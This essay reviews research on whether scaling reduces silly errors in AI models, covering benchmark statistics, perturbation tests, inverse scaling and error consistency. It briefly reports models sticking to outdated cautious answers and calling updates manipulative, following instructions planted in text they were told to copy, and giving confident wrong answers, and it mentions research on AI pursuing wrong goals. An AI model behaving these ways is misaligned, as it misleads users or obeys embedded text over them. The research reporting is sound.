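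The score itself is also somewhat uncertain. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the confidence intervals come from 10,000 resamples of the families. For each resample, a program draws 136 families at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It draws whole families because related prompts may fail together, so 544 prompts provide less independent evidence than 544 unrelated questions would. A simple calculation with 136 families gives Astra a margin of about 4.5 points either way. That margin leaves the order of closely matched models in doubt, but it is too small to explain the 12-point gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

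### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent AI errors are mistakes in the test. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes a procedure in which human reviewers check generated test questions. They count a question as faulty if its answer key is wrong, it can't be answered as written, or more than one option is correct.

Such faults especially distort a strict score. Suppose a flawless model took Humanity's First Exam and the key was wrong for ten of the 544 prompts, each in a different family. The model would score 98.2% on single attempts and 92.6% on family pass^4, almost the same as Astra. A reader who saw only these two numbers couldn't tell whether the model or the key was at fault.

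Repeated attempts help show whether the answer key is at fault. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly every time is marked wrong every time, so it loses points even on pass@4. Astra lost no points on the lenient family score. If that score requires a success on every prompt, as assumed above, wrong keys are unlikely to explain Astra's failures.

Ambiguous questions are harder to rule out. A model may choose one reasonable reading in one attempt and another in the next, and so score well on pass@4 but badly on pass^4, just like a model that makes careless mistakes. The mug question is slightly ambiguous, because somebody has to decide which mugs are in the "forefront".

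According to Faisal, at least three out of four human raters answered each seed in the final exam correctly, so few of those answer keys can be plainly wrong. But seeds make up only a quarter of the prompts, and someone could still make a mistake when changing the objects in a picture and working out the new answer.

Wrong answer keys can also hide progress. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions on a test have wrong keys, and an older and a newer model are both marked wrong on all 20. If the older model gets 1% of the other questions wrong and the newer one 0.1%, their measured error rates will be about 3.0% and 2.1%. A tenfold improvement then looks like a reduction of less than a third. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A tester who assumes that the few percent of questions a model still misses are all faulty will stop checking them and overlook the real failures among them.

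The remedy is to have people examine the questions one by one, which is slow. The reviewers in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* had help from GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, but made the final decision themselves. This saves effort, but the model might lead reviewers to a mistake that other models share. If that mistake got into the answer key, those models would look better than they are.

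Two reviewers also judged whether a reasonable solution needed the skill the question was meant to test, using a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. Kelly and colleagues wanted each seed to test one skill, so that a failure would show which skill was missing. But to answer the neon sign question, a model has to find the third letter of each word, recognise its colour, keep the colours in order and put semicolons between them. A wrong answer could come from any of these steps.

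### Most of the errors are about pictures

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers across the exam to visual perception. According to Rojas, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

However, 316 of the exam's 544 prompts (58%) contain pictures, so visual errors would be common even if models handled pictures and text equally well. With this adjustment, the models were at least about twice as likely to go wrong on a prompt with a picture as on one without. That is a substantial difference, but smaller than the 73% figure suggests.

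Kelly and colleagues also varied how much models reasoned before answering. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that a model can reread the words of a question while it reasons and correct an earlier misreading. If it miscounts the r's in "strawberry", it can spell the word out one letter at a time. It has no equally simple way to check a photograph, so if it misjudges which mugs have steam above them, further reasoning may build on the same mistake.

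Part of the unreliability on questions without pictures seems to come from the model using too little inference compute. That is encouraging for users who are willing to wait, but it is not evidence about scaling.

The exam is much less useful for measuring errors like the car wash answers. Only four of its families test common sense about the physical world, and two more test reasoning about causes or hypothetical situations. A model could fail all six, get everything else right and still score 95.6%, higher than any model has scored. The prompts also tend to spell out what the answer should contain, which may partly explain why Astra leads the table even though Zvi finds it poor at working out what users want.

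### How people did

Astra scored 97.8%, higher than the 90.8% that the raters who checked the exam averaged on a single attempt. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human figure is for seeds and Astra's covers all the prompts. The exam also excludes any seed that more than one of four raters got wrong, which favours the humans because their average could not have been below 75%.

With four raters per seed, an average of 90.8% means that one of them went wrong on about 50 of the 136 seeds. Some of these mistakes were probably slips, such as counting a mug twice, and others may have happened because the question was harder than it looked. Either way, many of these "elementary" questions are ones that an attentive adult sometimes gets wrong.

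The raters' 90.8% can't be compared directly with Astra's 92.4%, because the raters needed one right answer and Astra needed 16. If people's errors were equally likely on every attempt, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 right in only about 21% of families. The true figure would surely differ, because some questions are easier than others and a person who saw the same picture four times would remember the previous answer. But many people would also fail to get 16 out of 16.

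People can make up for this by checking one another, which is harder for a single model. If one rater miscounts the mugs, the other three usually don't, and the exam kept only seeds on which most raters were right. Astra's errors recurred in the same families, so several copies of Astra checking one another would catch fewer mistakes than several people whose errors were independent.

### Stronger models, weaker models and the past six months

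Kelly and colleagues chart 12 of the models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All 12 scored at least 98.5% on the lenient family measure, but their strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The weaker models could therefore solve nearly everything in the exam some of the time, and differed from the leaders in how consistently they did so.

Even so, a high lenient score is easy to get. A model with a 75% chance of success on each attempt would solve all four prompts in a family at least once about 98% of the time, but would get all 16 answers right only about 1% of the time. A lenient score near 100% therefore shows that a model can sometimes solve the prompts, but it may still get a quarter of its attempts wrong. The weakest model did better than this. Its strict score of 18.6% would correspond to an error rate of about 10% if errors were equally likely on every attempt.

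The chart includes "fast-tier" models, which companies offer as quicker alternatives to their best systems. These do worse as a group, but they can differ from the best systems in training and reasoning as well as size. The range from 18.6% to 92.4% is good evidence that some current models are far more reliable than others on easy questions, but weak evidence that size is the reason.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. This is probably true, but the way Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds exaggerates the progress. A seed entered the exam only if at least one of the five models from May and June got it wrong. The exam therefore tests new models on their predecessors' weaknesses and leaves out questions that only the new models would fail. Davis objected to Alexander's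 retests of GPT-3 for much the same reason.

The choice of those five models may also have affected the ranking. Two were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the weak points of Gemini and Claude models each had twice as many chances to shape the exam as those of OpenAI models. Newer Gemini and Claude models may share some of those weak points, which could have contributed a little to the lead of two OpenAI models, Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. This also makes it hard to argue that Google designed the test to favor its own models.

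Because of the same filter, Astra's 2.2% doesn't measure the rate of silly errors in ordinary use. Five models each tried every candidate question four times, so a question had 20 chances to cause a mistake and qualify. If every model had a 1% chance of error on each attempt, the question had about an 18% chance of qualifying, and with a 20% chance of error it was almost certain to qualify. The exam therefore contains far more troublesome questions than a random sample of easy ones would. Pictures also account for most of the exam's errors, whereas most everyday questions are text.

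Google has tried to stop models from learning the answers by keeping 432 of the prompts private and publishing only 112. The split also lets outsiders check for contamination later. If scores rise much faster on the published prompts than on the private ones, the published prompts, or close copies of them, have probably got into the training data.

To keep the exam up to date, Google invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December. Adding these questions will keep the exam difficult but make it a worse measure of progress. If Google replaces the questions that models have mastered with ones they fail, scores could stay level for years while models make fewer mistakes. To measure whether the error rate is falling, Google would need to keep running the original 544 prompts and add a second set of easy questions, chosen without checking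 whether models get them wrong.

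## Tests that change an easy question slightly

A model that answers the same question correctly every time may have learned a general method or only that question. To find out which, testers keep the task fixed and change something that shouldn't matter, such as a name, a number, the layout or an irrelevant remark. Such a change is a perturbation if the question stays equally hard for a person. (The families of related prompts in Humanity's First Exam follow the same idea.) Testers then measure how far the average score falls and how much scores vary across the versions.

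One sum can take three forms:

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice Friday's number. How many is that? | 190 |
| New numbers | The same, with 31 on Friday and 46 on Saturday | 139 |
| Irrelevant clause | The plain version, adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 |

The version about small kiwis comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

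### School sums with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school word problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and added conditions so that the answers still made sense. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each. Anyone can generate fresh numbers from the templates, so memorised answers don't help, though a developer could still train a model on the templates.

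They tested 25 models, all now at least two years old. Some of the average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 46 | 40.1 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

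Changing only the names in the questions made little difference to average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. They suggested contamination as one explanation, since GSM8K is public.

The statistics behind this are disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues report in an appendix that Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected to this in 2025, because the original score is itself an estimate from only 100 questions. For a model that got 87 of them right, the standard error is

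√(0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 3.4 percentage points,

which gives a margin of about 6.6 points either way. Most of the falls were smaller than that. Ivanova and her co-authors used a test that allows for uncertainty on both sides and found no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but they don't accept those assumptions.

The spread could also be due to chance. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, but the standard deviation of its scores was 3.0 points. That is less than the roughly 4.1 points expected on sets of 100 questions if a model had an independent 79% chance of getting each one right.

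Even so, the spread is evidence of brittleness. If Gemma had solved each template either every time or never, its score would have been the same on all 50 sets. A model that always solved 61 templates, never solved three and solved the other 36 half the time would average 79% with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is almost exactly Gemma's result. Mirzadeh and colleagues set nearly all the models to choose the most probable token each time, so random sampling can't explain why Gemma solved one version of a question and failed another.

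The published scores also seem to contain mistakes. In five pairs of models, the base version and the version with further training have the same score, to one decimal place, on the new questions. For example, Llama3-8B and its further-trained version scored 61% and 74% on the original questions but are both listed at 74.6% on the new ones. This is probably a copying error, and it makes the count of 21 models out of 25 less reliable.

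These doubts don't explain why adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points. In one question, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the irrelevant clause is that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

A few of the added clauses are arguably relevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer key ignores the donation and gives $60, while o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A reader could reasonably assume that the condition matters. But confusion about what the tester wanted can't fully explain the errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two of the smaller models eight solved examples in which the right answer ignored such a clause, and one model did no better while the other did slightly worse.

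The three Gemma 2 models give a rough test of whether size helps. The larger ones solved more of the questions with an irrelevant clause, but they didn't keep a larger share of their original scores. The smallest model kept 39%, the middle one 28% and the largest 34%. GPT-4o kept 66% and o1-preview 83%, but o1-preview did more reasoning before it answered, so its advantage may not come from size.

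### Alice's brother

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a much shorter problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters each brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one for Alice, and the usual mistake was to leave Alice out.

The researchers wrote four versions of the question with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 64.9% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43.1%, averaged over several prompts, including one that told the models not to show any working. Most other models were right less than 20% of the time.

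GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. Each result came from 60 runs, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer wouldn't have helped, because the most common answer on the difficult versions was wrong.

Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same family, including how many girls there were in total, which is again Alice's sisters plus one. Nearly all the models got this right, even ones that had never solved the original problem. They could therefore add one and recognise that Alice was a girl, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters. This is much like the car wash failures, where a model had a fact but didn't use it.

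When the researchers added the redundant sentence "Alice is female", GPT-4o was right nearly every time if Alice had one or two sisters but did much worse if she had four or six. This result suggests that the number of sisters mattered, but four versions are too few to be sure, and the order in which the problem mentioned brothers and sisters also changed.

Size helped with the average. Nearly all models with fewer than 13 billion parameters were right less than 10% of the time, about as often as a guess at a small number would be. The widest swings occurred among the best models, which might suggest that larger models are more brittle. But a model that is almost always wrong has no room to swing. If a model's average success rate over two equally common versions is *p*, the gap between them can be at most

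2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

The gap can't exceed 10 points when the average is 5% or 95%, but it can reach 100 points when the average is 50%. As models improve from very poor to very good, the spread in their scores may therefore grow and then shrink, so comparing the spreads of a weak model and a stronger one can be misleading.

OpenAI's o1-preview was reliable on some versions. On a harder problem about cousins, it was right almost every time with all six sets of numbers, while GPT-4o was right less than 20% of the time. But on another problem, about two overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview's success rate ranged from below 60% to above 80% when only one number changed.

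Publishing such a test can also spoil it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than most models on the cousins problem, but Anthropic released it after Nezhurina and colleagues had published their first problems, so they suspect that its post-training included similar ones.

### Changing one character

Most studies of this kind change something in the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the examples at the start of the prompt. Testers often include these solved questions to show a model what kind of answer they want. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators, including commas, question marks and hash signs, and subtracted each model's worst score from its best.

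On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changing the separator changed the score by 29.1 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B. The larger model had better overall scores on all three tests but was no less sensitive to the separator. The paper concludes that this kind of brittleness doesn't improve with scale.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from one pair of models. The gap between the best and worst scores also depends heavily on the worst separator. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU, a test of mostly academic knowledge, when the separator was "@", and 33.0% when it was "?". It averaged 69.3% over all 30 separators, so it must have averaged about 70.6% without "?". The question mark accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. If Su and colleagues had left it out, GPT-4o would have looked much more robust.

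Picking the worst of 30 separators is a small version of the deliberate search that researchers use to break strong systems. It helps find a weakness, but it exaggerates how much the choice of separator usually matters. Su and colleagues recommend separating examples with a line break, and someone who does so would rarely encounter the problem. They also found that naming the separator in the prompt raised one Qwen model's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

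Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place by changing the separator. A small lead on a test that uses only one format may therefore be due to the format.

### Damaged working

Models often continue work that a person or another program has begun. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and had them finish the solutions. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of damage and measured each model's accuracy after correct steps and after damaged ones. They define robustness as accuracy after damaged steps divided by accuracy after correct steps, so a model that loses no accuracy has a robustness of 1.

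| Damage to the working | Average accuracy, undamaged and damaged | Robustness gained with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 96.4%, 78.4% | 0.194 |
| Changed units | 94.8%, 86.2% | 0.065 |
| Missing steps | 95.2%, 93.0% | 0.031 |
| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | 96.4%, 93.5% | 0.026 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 97.8%, 97.4% | 0.006 |

Model size was most strongly associated with resistance to wrong arithmetic. In one problem, the supplied working added 42 and 14 and got 54. GPT-4o-mini continued with 54 and reached a wrong answer. In another problem, the working gave 40 minus 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash's answer described the error as a typo and corrected it.

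Among three Mistral models, the larger ones lost less accuracy after wrong arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for the model with 3 billion parameters, from 98% to 69% for the one with 8 billion, and from 97% to 89% for the one with 675 billion. Comparisons across companies are less certain because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the closed models, and the models also differ in training.

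Even the small models nearly always ignored irrelevant remarks, so larger models had almost no room to improve. The small figures at the bottom of the table therefore don't show that scale fails to help with such remarks.

Even strong models lost accuracy when the units were changed. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 91%. Some of this drop may be a grading error. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions don't specify a unit, so a model that copies the altered working and answers in seconds instead of minutes may be essentially correct.

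GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost no accuracy when irrelevant remarks were added to the working, but this doesn't show how recent models would do on Oliver's kiwis, where the irrelevant clause is in the question. Ignoring a digression in a correct solution is much easier than deciding which facts in a question matter. The altered working still contained every correct step, and in one published example it ended with the answer. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both studies, lost only 4 points from irrelevant remarks in the working but about 38 from an irrelevant clause in the question.

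### When the new detail does matter

A model that ignored every added detail would solve the kiwi problem but fail when a detail changes the correct answer. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 models for this failure. They took multiple-choice questions and added a short update that made a different option correct. For example, it is sensible to leave an unfamiliar process running on a file server if a routine compression job is due, but if thousands of files then turn out to be encrypted, someone should stop it at once.

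The test measured how often a model that had answered correctly before the update kept that answer after it. On one group of 125 questions about dividing a limited resource, all 12 models scored above 90% without the update. With the update, Qwen3-32B kept its old answer 13.7% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 90.0% of the time.

Choi and Kwon conclude that ordinary accuracy doesn't predict this kind of brittleness. Their figures support this, since Llama-3.1-8B had the second-best ordinary score, 96.0%. Across the 12 models, better ordinary scores correlated with more brittleness, at about 0.57, but 12 models are too few to establish a real relationship. The ordinary scores also ranged only from 91.2% to 97.6%, which is too narrow to predict much or to help anyone choose between the models.

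These questions were about safety, and sticking to the old answer wasn't always silly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stuck to it in about half of the resource questions. In 67% of the 21 failures that Choi and Kwon analysed across all their safety questions, the model treated the update as made up or manipulative. They consider this excessive suspicion, but admit that an unverified message telling a model to abandon caution looks much like an attempt to manipulate it.

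Two sets of everyday questions are better evidence about silly errors. On these, the models kept the outdated answer 15.1% of the time on average, compared with 32.4% on the safety questions. Even recent models sometimes failed to act on a plain new fact, with GPT-5.4 keeping the outdated answer 10.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8.4%. Model size again didn't reliably predict the error rate, which was almost identical for Llama-3.1-8B (21.8%) and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B (22.1%).

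Some of these failures may come from faulty questions, because an AI model wrote the updates. After two people checked 88 of the safety questions, Choi and Kwon rejected five.

### How often it matters, and how people would do

These tests don't measure how often people ask questions like the altered ones. GPT-4o got 5.1% of word problems wrong when the names and numbers were changed, and 36.9% wrong when an irrelevant clause was added. At those rates, its overall error rate would be about 5.4% if one problem in a hundred contained such a clause, and 21% if half did.

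A high proportion of real questions could contain irrelevant details. School problems usually include only the numbers a pupil needs, but someone who pastes in a bill or an email will also include dates, reference numbers and last year's prices. By contrast, few chatbot users will ever separate a list of solved examples with question marks. To estimate an error rate for ordinary use, a tester would have to start from questions people have really asked and count how often each complication occurs.

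Human scores are just as important. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary as much as the models did when only the names changed. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Some pupils might well subtract the five small kiwis because they have learned to use every number in a school problem. Adults would probably do better, though more than a quarter of the people in Opper's poll chose to walk to the car wash.

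A fair test of humans would give each person only one version of each question, because someone who had just added up Oliver's kiwis would notice the new clause about small ones and guess that it was a trick. A model that starts each question in a fresh conversation doesn't get that hint.

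## Comparisons of smaller and larger models

A direct way to test whether scaling reduces silly mistakes is to give the same easy questions to small and large models from one family. Developers usually train every size in a family by much the same method on the same kind of text, so if the larger models make fewer silly mistakes, scale is the likely reason.

Outsiders can rarely run this test on the strongest systems, because companies seldom publish their models' sizes and may train their cheap and expensive models differently. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open model families such as Qwen3 and Llama, which are weaker than the best closed models, or from older models that companies let researchers test.

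### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models usually do better, but on some tasks performance gets worse as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. The contest attracted 99 submissions, 11 of which won $5,000 each. The organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of the public models.

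Contract workers agreed with the answer key on at least 98% of the examples they checked from each winning task. They could look things up, and a few of the tasks, such as rounding to significant figures, require some schooling. But an ordinary adult would find most of the questions easy.

One winning task added the word "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. One example was what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models scored at about chance. In many model families, larger models scored below chance because they chose answers like "dog".

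Suppose that *k* is the chance that a model connects beagles with dogs, and *n* is the chance that it then takes account of "not". If it guesses whenever it fails to make the connection, then

accuracy = ½(1 − *k*) + *kn*.

With some invented values, this gives:

| Model | *k* | *n* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.1 | 14% |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.95 | 95% |

When *n* is below one half, learning more about dogs lowers the score. The medium model scores lower than the small one, although it has learned half of what the task requires. McKenzie and colleagues call the easier question, what a beagle *is*, a distractor task.

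They suggest three other causes. A model may imitate mistakes that people make in its training text, pick up a misleading pattern from the solved examples in a prompt, or repeat a memorised phrase instead of following the user's instructions. When a prompt asked for a quote ending in "heavy" and began "Absence makes the heart grow", larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". GPT-4 did worse on this task than every GPT-3 model. McCoy and colleagues found the same bias towards probable text in cipher tasks.

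Post-training, the further training developers do to improve a model's responses, didn't always help. In another task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including any spelling mistakes. Larger models corrected the mistakes more often, and the trend was stronger in two post-trained model families.

Some of the tasks were flawed. In a test of simple logic, the correct answer was always "Yes", and most model families went from nearly 100% accuracy at small sizes to nearly 0% at large ones. The larger models might have reasoned badly, or they might have become more likely to answer "No" whatever the question.

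The contest shows that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is, because the contestants were looking for examples of it. Even so, most entries didn't win. The organisers withheld the larger prizes, of up to $100,000, partly because many entries hadn't shown that the failures would have serious consequences in practice.

### Trends that reversed in larger models

Google researchers soon tested the PaLM family of models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, report that PaLM's performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling, and improved throughout on one.

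They suggest the same explanation as in the beagle example, that medium-sized models can do the distractor task but only larger ones can ignore it and do the real task.

The term "U-shaped" can overstate the recovery. Wei and colleagues tested only four sizes of PaLM, so a rise at the end of the curve could depend on a single model. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on the "not" questions and the altered quotes, PaLM's largest model was only slightly better than the next largest and still worse than the smallest.

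A small change to the prompt often helped more. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, accuracy no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the logic task was almost perfect at every size, and accuracy on the "not" questions rose with size. This is good evidence that the models could do these tasks, but most users don't put solved examples in their questions.

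GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the logic task, though it still did poorly on the altered quotes. On another task, which required models to copy sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, performance first improved with scale, then declined as larger models began to follow those instructions. An upward or downward trend among small models is therefore weak evidence about much larger ones.

### Fewer evasions and more wrong answers

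A larger model's errors may also be harder to notice. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, an open model built by a scientific collaboration. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, and ranged from easy to very hard. The researchers used 15 wordings for each subject and classified each response as correct, wrong or avoidant (not answering the question).

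Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers, but they also gave more wrong ones, because they avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided one. Most models still made mistakes on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in questions of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails on "Add 3913 and 92" until the user rewrites it as "3913 + 92 =".

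They also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they considered difficult, and a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer for someone who can't spot the mistake. People judged answers reliably only for easy sums and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple.

Comparing the GPT models doesn't separate the effects of size and post-training, but LLaMA and BLOOM include nine pairs of models that differ only in post-training. Zhou and colleagues found that post-training greatly reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. Wrong answers also became more common with scale among models without post-training, so post-training wasn't the only cause.

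One objection is that "avoidant" covers too much. It includes sensible refusals, but also text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which was common among models without post-training. Zhou and colleagues' measure of prudence gives a model the same credit for rambling as for admitting that it doesn't know. The choice of measure can also determine whether a newer model looks better or worse, as these invented results for 100 questions show:

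| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 65 |
| Avoidant | 70 | 5 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers given | 67% | 32% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct | 22% | 86% |

The newer model gives more wrong answers, but its answers are much more likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the last row, which is useful for judging whether a model avoids questions it can't answer correctly. However, a user choosing between these two models would almost certainly want the newer one.

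Another problem is their difficulty scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how often people would expect an average person to fail. Of the three sums they print as examples, the easiest is 24,427 plus 7,120, which is rated about 35. The easiest of their three science examples is rated 37. Many people may therefore make some of the same mistakes as the models on the easier questions.

The models are also old. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they left out systems that use tools or sophisticated reasoning. In a companion document, they list dozens of similar failures by models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they call the examples anecdotal, so the list can't provide an error rate. The best models have since become much more accurate on easy questions, although even Astra failed some of the ones in Humanity's First Exam.

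The title of Zhou and colleagues' paper is also broader than its findings, because the larger models with more post-training were less sensitive to wording. Su and colleagues found the opposite when they tested two Llama models with different separators, but Zhou and colleagues compared many more models and used wordings that people might naturally choose.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

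*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeat the same mistake, to learn whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The method also applies to silly errors.

They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's bias is the error in its average answer, and its variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if none of the error is consistent.

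They calculate this in several ways. The simplest uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one. For the car wash question, "drive" is represented as (1, 0) and "walk" as (0, 1). "Drive" is correct, so each "walk" answer has an error of 1² + 1² = 2.

GPT-5 chose driving in seven of Opper's ten runs, so its average error was 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Its average answer, (0.7, 0.3), was 0.3 from the truth in both positions, so its squared bias was 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The remaining 0.42 was variance, so its error-incoherence was 0.42/0.6, or 70%.

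| Correct answers out of ten | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For a single question with two options, this version of error-incoherence always equals the success rate. A model that improves from two correct answers in ten to nine in ten makes one eighth as many errors but becomes far more "incoherent". Across several such questions, the measure equals the share of wrong answers that would become right if someone asked again, so high incoherence can be good for users. Wrong answers becoming right on a second try made the retests of GPT-3 look too good.

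Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size by testing Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions. They collected 30 answers per question from each model, using ten different sets of solved examples. The variance includes some brittleness, since changing the examples can change the answer. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty.

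Larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as model size increased, so a larger share of the remaining errors were ones the model made every time. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, but Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy.

The result for easy questions suggests that scaling leaves fewer but more consistent errors. This fits Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam, where its failures clustered in a few families. But mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, and Hägele and colleagues assume that there are none. Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions, one of which has the wrong option marked as correct, and a model chooses the truly correct option 95% of the time on every question. Its measured error-incoherence is about 80%. If the model improves to 99.9%,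 this falls to about 9%, even though it has no consistent errors of its own, because the faulty question now causes most of its apparent errors.

The questions are also only relatively easy, since MMLU consists mostly of academic questions. The same analysis on questions like the car wash one would be more informative about silly errors, but nobody seems to have done it.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer pattern for reasoning length. Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Qwen3 all made less consistent errors on questions that led to longer reasoning. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

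An association between longer reasoning and inconsistency doesn't show that the reasoning causes it, because a model may reason for longer on an attempt that is already going badly. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several answers helped more. The formula predicts that averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged, and tests with up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini confirmed this. However, averaging can't undo a mistake an agent has already made, such as deleting a file.

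They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. That may be right, but incoherence is a share of the errors and doesn't measure how many there are. A model that made one silly error in a million answers could have an error-incoherence of 90%.

### Errors that build up within an answer

In long answers, one mistake may lead to another. In the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) claims that this problem gets worse with scale and that bigger language models are less reliable. Chakrabarti asked 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters for long factual answers, checked the individual claims, and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed between the start and the end of an answer.

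The first two columns below show his figures for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, one of his three tests. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
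| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The relative increase generally grows with model size, which is what the title refers to. But each larger model made fewer unsupported claims than the next smaller one, at the start and at the end. On the other two tests, the 32-billion-parameter model made slightly more unsupported claims overall than the 14-billion-parameter one, but both made far fewer than the smallest model. Most people would call the larger models more reliable.

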